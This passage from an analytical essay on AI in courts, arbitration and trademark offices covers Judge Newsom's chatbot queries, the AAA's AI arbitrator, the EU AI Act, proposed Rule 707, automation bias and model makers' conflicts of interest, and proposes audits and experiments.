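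The judge reasoned that a chatbot's answer depends on its training data and how the user words the question, and that chatbots can invent cases and facts. She wrote that, at that stage of the technology, AI could be used only for preliminary research. She then compared the shoes and a chart of the designs herself and found that the company had copied many of the designs.

Models invent fewer facts than they did in 2023, but the objection about wording still applies. Even an answer about reputation that contained no invented facts would be a poor substitute for evidence from Indian shoppers, because a model may have learned about Louboutin mostly from foreign magazines and films.

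The ruling is a weak test of how much a chatbot's answer can influence a court, because one of the defendant's partners had already promised not to copy the designs and little remained to decide. The judge ordered the defendant to pay 200,000 rupees in costs, and 2.5 million in damages if it broke the promise. In both this case and the ARTPENGUIN case, ChatGPT helped one side make its argument, but a person compared the products or marks.

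### Judges who ask for themselves

Judges have also consulted chatbots on their own initiative. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) examines two opinions by the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom. In one of them, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), he asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Dictionaries had not helped, and he had thought about the question for "hours and hours (and hours)". The answers could not have changed the outcome, which depended on other points of law.

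Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked several models a question about statutory wording several times and looked for a "common core" in their answers. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a case about a dog left in a hot car, a dissenting judge in Washington, D.C., quoted ChatGPT on what is common knowledge. In response, a colleague raised concerns about privacy, security, reliability and bias.

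Newsom published how he used the chatbots, so others could criticize it. Nielsen and colleagues found his first experiment brittle and poorly documented, and showed how other software could have run many queries, saved every answer and displayed the differences. They blamed part of the problem on the chat window, which shows one polished answer and hides how much the next might differ.

They also suspect that judges will turn to models mainly in hard cases, where models are least reliable. A judge would hardly need help with a pirated copy of *Otto Minds the Lamp*, but might well ask a model about *Bramble's Bright Idea*, where a small change in the question could reverse the model's answer.

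### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has gone further than most institutions in bringing AI into arbitration, a private alternative to court. Its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced on 3 November 2025 an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The AAA trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with examples labeled by experts. Both parties must agree to use it.

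American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process, which the table summarizes.

| Stage | What the AI produces | What people do | Do the parties see the AI's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of the claims, exhibits and law | The parties check and correct them | Yes |
| Case summary | A timeline and an account of each side's position | The parties comment for the arbitrator | Yes |
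| Key issues | An analysis of the points in dispute | The arbitrator reviews it and gives feedback | No |
| Award | A draft decision | The arbitrator revises and issues it | Only the final award |

The parties can correct the AI's account of what they said, but not its reasoning about who should win. If the draft gets a contract clause wrong and the arbitrator doesn't notice, the losing party first sees the mistake in the final award.

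The AAA says "early results" show cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less, though neither figure measures whether the awards are right. *The AI Arbitrator*, published by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in May 2026, reports that the service had not issued its first award as of March, so the early results may come from later cases or from trials of the system. Without the number of cases, they are little more than a marketing claim. Parties who agree to use the service may also have simpler disputes than those who don't, which would save time with any arbitrator.

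Human sign-off also has a legal purpose. Bloomberg Law's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes the view that US courts might not enforce an award that no person had approved. But a signature may not be enough. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors, such as invented cases.

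### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts, or if they are used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. A German court would be using a high-risk system if it had a model compare two pieces of furniture, but not if it used a model only to schedule hearings. The people who build and use high-risk systems must manage the risks and make sure humans can oversee the results. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments move the date to 2 December 2027.

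The high-risk category covers tools for the decision-maker, so it would not stop a trademark applicant from using ChatGPT to write a defense. It is less clear whether the category covers tools used by a trademark office. The office is an administrative body, but when it decides an opposition, it hears both sides and applies the law to the facts, much as a court does.

### What American evidence rules leave open

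Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert who relies on an AI program must show that the method is reliable, but the rule does not clearly apply when someone presents the program's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, gives the example of a program that compares two works of art for similarity. The program's errors could be hidden in its software, and nobody can cross-examine it.

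The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap and published it for comment in August 2025. Its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) mentions two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Some people thought the rule premature. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many objected that the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad.

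In May 2026, the committee decided to study the proposal further instead of sending it on for approval. Under its revised draft, anyone offering AI evidence without an expert witness would have to show that the evidence will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

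Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the draft rule could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

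The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes using the rule against hearsay instead, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. In Bellin's example, a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, and no current rule squarely forbids that testimony. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and a model can't be cross-examined. Bellin could reply that a hearsay rule should keep out evidence for that very reason.

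Suppose Reyes's lawyer has an assistant run *Otto* and *Bramble* through a model and offers the verdict as evidence. Under the revised draft of Rule 707, Reyes would ordinarily need an expert to defend the method. The expert would have little to cite, because even CopyJudge's largest test measured replication, not infringement. But the rule would not apply to a judge who privately asked a chatbot the same question, because nobody would be offering the answer as evidence. Neither side could respond unless the judge disclosed the exchange, as Newsom did.

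### The same mistake in every case

A human examiner who misunderstands one kind of similarity affects only the cases they handle, but a model used across an office can repeat the mistake in every examiner's cases. An office might decide 10,000 oppositions a year, 500 of them about names that sound alike but look different. If its model gets 30% of those 500 wrong, it will make 150 similar mistakes a year. That is only 1.5% of all cases, so the office's overall accuracy could still look excellent.

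The harm could then grow because a single model produces no contrary decisions. With several human examiners, a trademark owner who loses can cite another examiner's decision that went the other way. Without such decisions, the model's mistake starts to look like settled practice, and applicants learn that sound-alike names get through. If the office trains its next model on these decisions, the mistake becomes part of what that model is trained to treat as correct.

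One advantage of a shared error is that the office can correct it everywhere at once, but it has to find the error first. A random audit of 200 decisions would include about ten sound-alike disputes and three of the mistakes, which an auditor could easily dismiss as bad luck. An audit of 100 sound-alike disputes would find about 30 mistakes, but only if somebody thinks to check that category.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models often agreed with one another but not with the court, so a second model may miss the first one's mistakes. An office should have examiners decide a small random share of cases without any AI. Those decisions would give it an independent comparison when the model or the market changes.

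### Writing for the machine

Lawyers have always adapted their arguments to the judge, but they can't repeatedly test those arguments on a human judge beforehand. A model lets them do something close to that. The American Arbitration Association sells a Resolution Simulator, powered by the AI Arbitrator, which predicts how an arbitrator might decide a case that hasn't been filed yet. It can help a party abandon a weak claim or settle early. A party could also use it to test which version of a brief gets the most favorable result.

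Suppose each draft has a 30% chance of a favorable simulated result. After ten independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A draft that won only because of random variation between runs would have no advantage in the real case, but one that won because of its wording could keep its advantage. That would favor a large publisher, which can afford to test many more drafts than an illustrator can. A human arbitrator might notice that the argument is weak, but would first encounter it in the AI's summary.

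Trademark applicants could do the same with names. Katyal and Kesari discuss registration as an "adversarial machine learning problem", in which people change an input to get the output they want. An applicant might alter a spelling until the program stops reporting a conflict, even though the name still sounds the same to a shopper.

An institution could keep its model secret, but then nobody outside could check it for bias. It could instead release a public version for anyone to test and use several different models to decide cases, so that a brief tuned to one of them has less effect. Giving both sides' advocates the same background material might also help, although Suttle and Lillis found no statistically significant effect when they tried it.

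### Deferring to the draft

In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns that arbitrators may come to review the system's work instead of judging the dispute themselves. She cites research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. The danger may be greater when the system drafts a full decision than when it only gives a score, because approving a draft requires only a signature, while rejecting it means writing a new decision.

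In an experiment that Nielsen and colleagues cite, an arbitrary starting number influenced judges' and law students' sentencing decisions at least as much as precedent did. A judge who sees that a model rates two books 82% similar may likewise start from that figure and adjust too little. The judge's decision would then seem to confirm the model's rating, even though the rating had influenced it.

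People can also be wrong when they overrule a machine. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study in which only about 10% of judges outperformed a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Those predictions can be checked against what the defendants later did, but there is no such check on whether Cole took too much from Reyes. An institution therefore can't assume that overruling the model more often, or less often, is better.

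The obvious safeguard is for the arbitrator to write down a tentative decision before seeing the AI's. The anchoring experiment supports this idea but did not test it. The AAA could test it by planting the same error in the AI's drafts for a set of practice cases. Half the arbitrators would see the draft immediately and the other half only after they had reached a view, and the AAA would count how many in each group caught the error. It could also publish how often arbitrators change the AI's result in real cases. A rate near zero would be worrying unless independent arbitrators reached the same results without seeing the draft.

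The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias. A warning on the screen might meet this requirement but have little effect on a busy judge's decisions, so courts should measure that effect.

### Reasons written after the verdict

Using a model only after reaching a decision still carries risks. In a Chinese court that John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li observed, judges decided first and then prompted a model to justify the decision. Nielsen and colleagues quote the two researchers' concern that such reasons always support the judge's first view, so the judge can easily overlook errors in them. The judge may also miss weak points that writing the opinion would have revealed.

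An appeal can be much less useful when a model writes the reasons for a judge's ruling. Suppose a judge rules for Reyes out of annoyance at Cole's use of an image generator, and a model then writes a three-page opinion that discusses fireflies and herring but not the annoyance. Cole's lawyers will spend the appeal on the reasons in the opinion, and the higher court may find those acceptable.

The same thing can happen when the model decides the case, because its explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. Someone can test the explanation by changing the facts it relies on. If the jars are the stated reason for the verdict, for example, the tester can remove them from both descriptions and run the model several more times. If the verdict stays the same, the jars probably weren't decisive. Arbel and Hoffman's experiment with altered contracts suggests that this method can work,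 but copyright will be harder because removing one element from a picture can alter its whole composition.

When a judge decides and a model only drafts, this test checks the model instead of the judge. The court would need to keep the prompts and the judge's notes from before the drafting began, so that a reviewing court could see whether the reasons came before or after the verdict.

### Names that nobody files

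A search tool that warns too often can do harm even if no dispute arises. Suppose applicants check 1,000 names, 100 of which conflict with an earlier trademark. The tool catches 90% of the conflicts but also warns about 20% of the harmless names.

| | Name would conflict | Name would not conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool warns | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Tool does not warn | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

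Two-thirds of the warnings are wrong. If half of the applicants who receive a warning give up, they will abandon 45 names that would have caused trouble and 90 that they could have used lawfully. A large company can pay a lawyer to review the warning, but a small publisher may choose another name.

The seller of the tool has little reason to fix this. A customer who is sued over a name the tool approved will complain, but one who dropped a harmless name will never learn that it was harmless. The error doesn't appear in official records either, because nobody applied to register the dropped names, so a tool trained on those records would learn nothing from the 90 lost names.

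Sellers could reduce the harm by listing the earlier trademarks behind each warning and reporting both error rates. Katyal and Kesari made a start by testing experimentally how well search engines find possible conflicts. To measure the deterrent effect, researchers could give some applicants only the list of conflicts and others the list with a risk score, then have trademark lawyers assess the names each group abandoned.

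### When the model's maker is a defendant

Some companies that build the leading models are being sued for copyright infringement, so they have an interest in how courts define it. Taylor Wessing's *AI and Copyright Case Tracker* lists a pending claim by Penguin Random House against OpenAI in Munich, dated March 2026. The publisher says ChatGPT reproduces a children's series about a little dragon in recognizable form and generates illustrations of its characters. The claim involves much the same questions as Reyes's. In the United States, newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly reproducing protected articles in their models (European Commission, 2025).

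In the UK Intellectual Property Office's *In the Matter of Application No. UK00003983937* (2026), OpenAI opposed a Beijing company's application to register ChatGLM as a trademark. If the office had asked ChatGPT whether ChatGLM was confusingly similar to OpenAI's trademark, it would have been using one party's product to decide the case.

A company's interests could affect a model's verdicts even if the company never tampered with them. It might train the model to describe its own outputs as transformed or merely inspired by earlier work, and the model might then apply the same generous standard to Cole. But a company worried about lawsuits may instead train its model to be cautious about anything that resembles a protected work. We therefore cannot infer from the conflict of interest which way a model is biased, or whether it is biased at all.

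Human judges normally step aside when they have a financial stake in a case. A court could likewise refuse to use a company's model in any dispute where the company is a party. That would not be enough for copyright, because a narrow definition of substantial similarity in a dispute between two picture books could later help an AI company in its own case. Using another company's model may not help if that company faces similar copyright claims.

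Researchers could test for such a lean by giving models from several companies the same pairs of pictures and changing only who is said to have produced the second one. The defendant would be an illustrator in one version, the model's own maker in another, and a rival AI company in a third. If a model found infringement less often when its own maker was the defendant, a court would have good reason not to use it. A general lean toward defendants would be harder to detect because it would affect all three versions, so the study would also need human panels to judge the same pairs.
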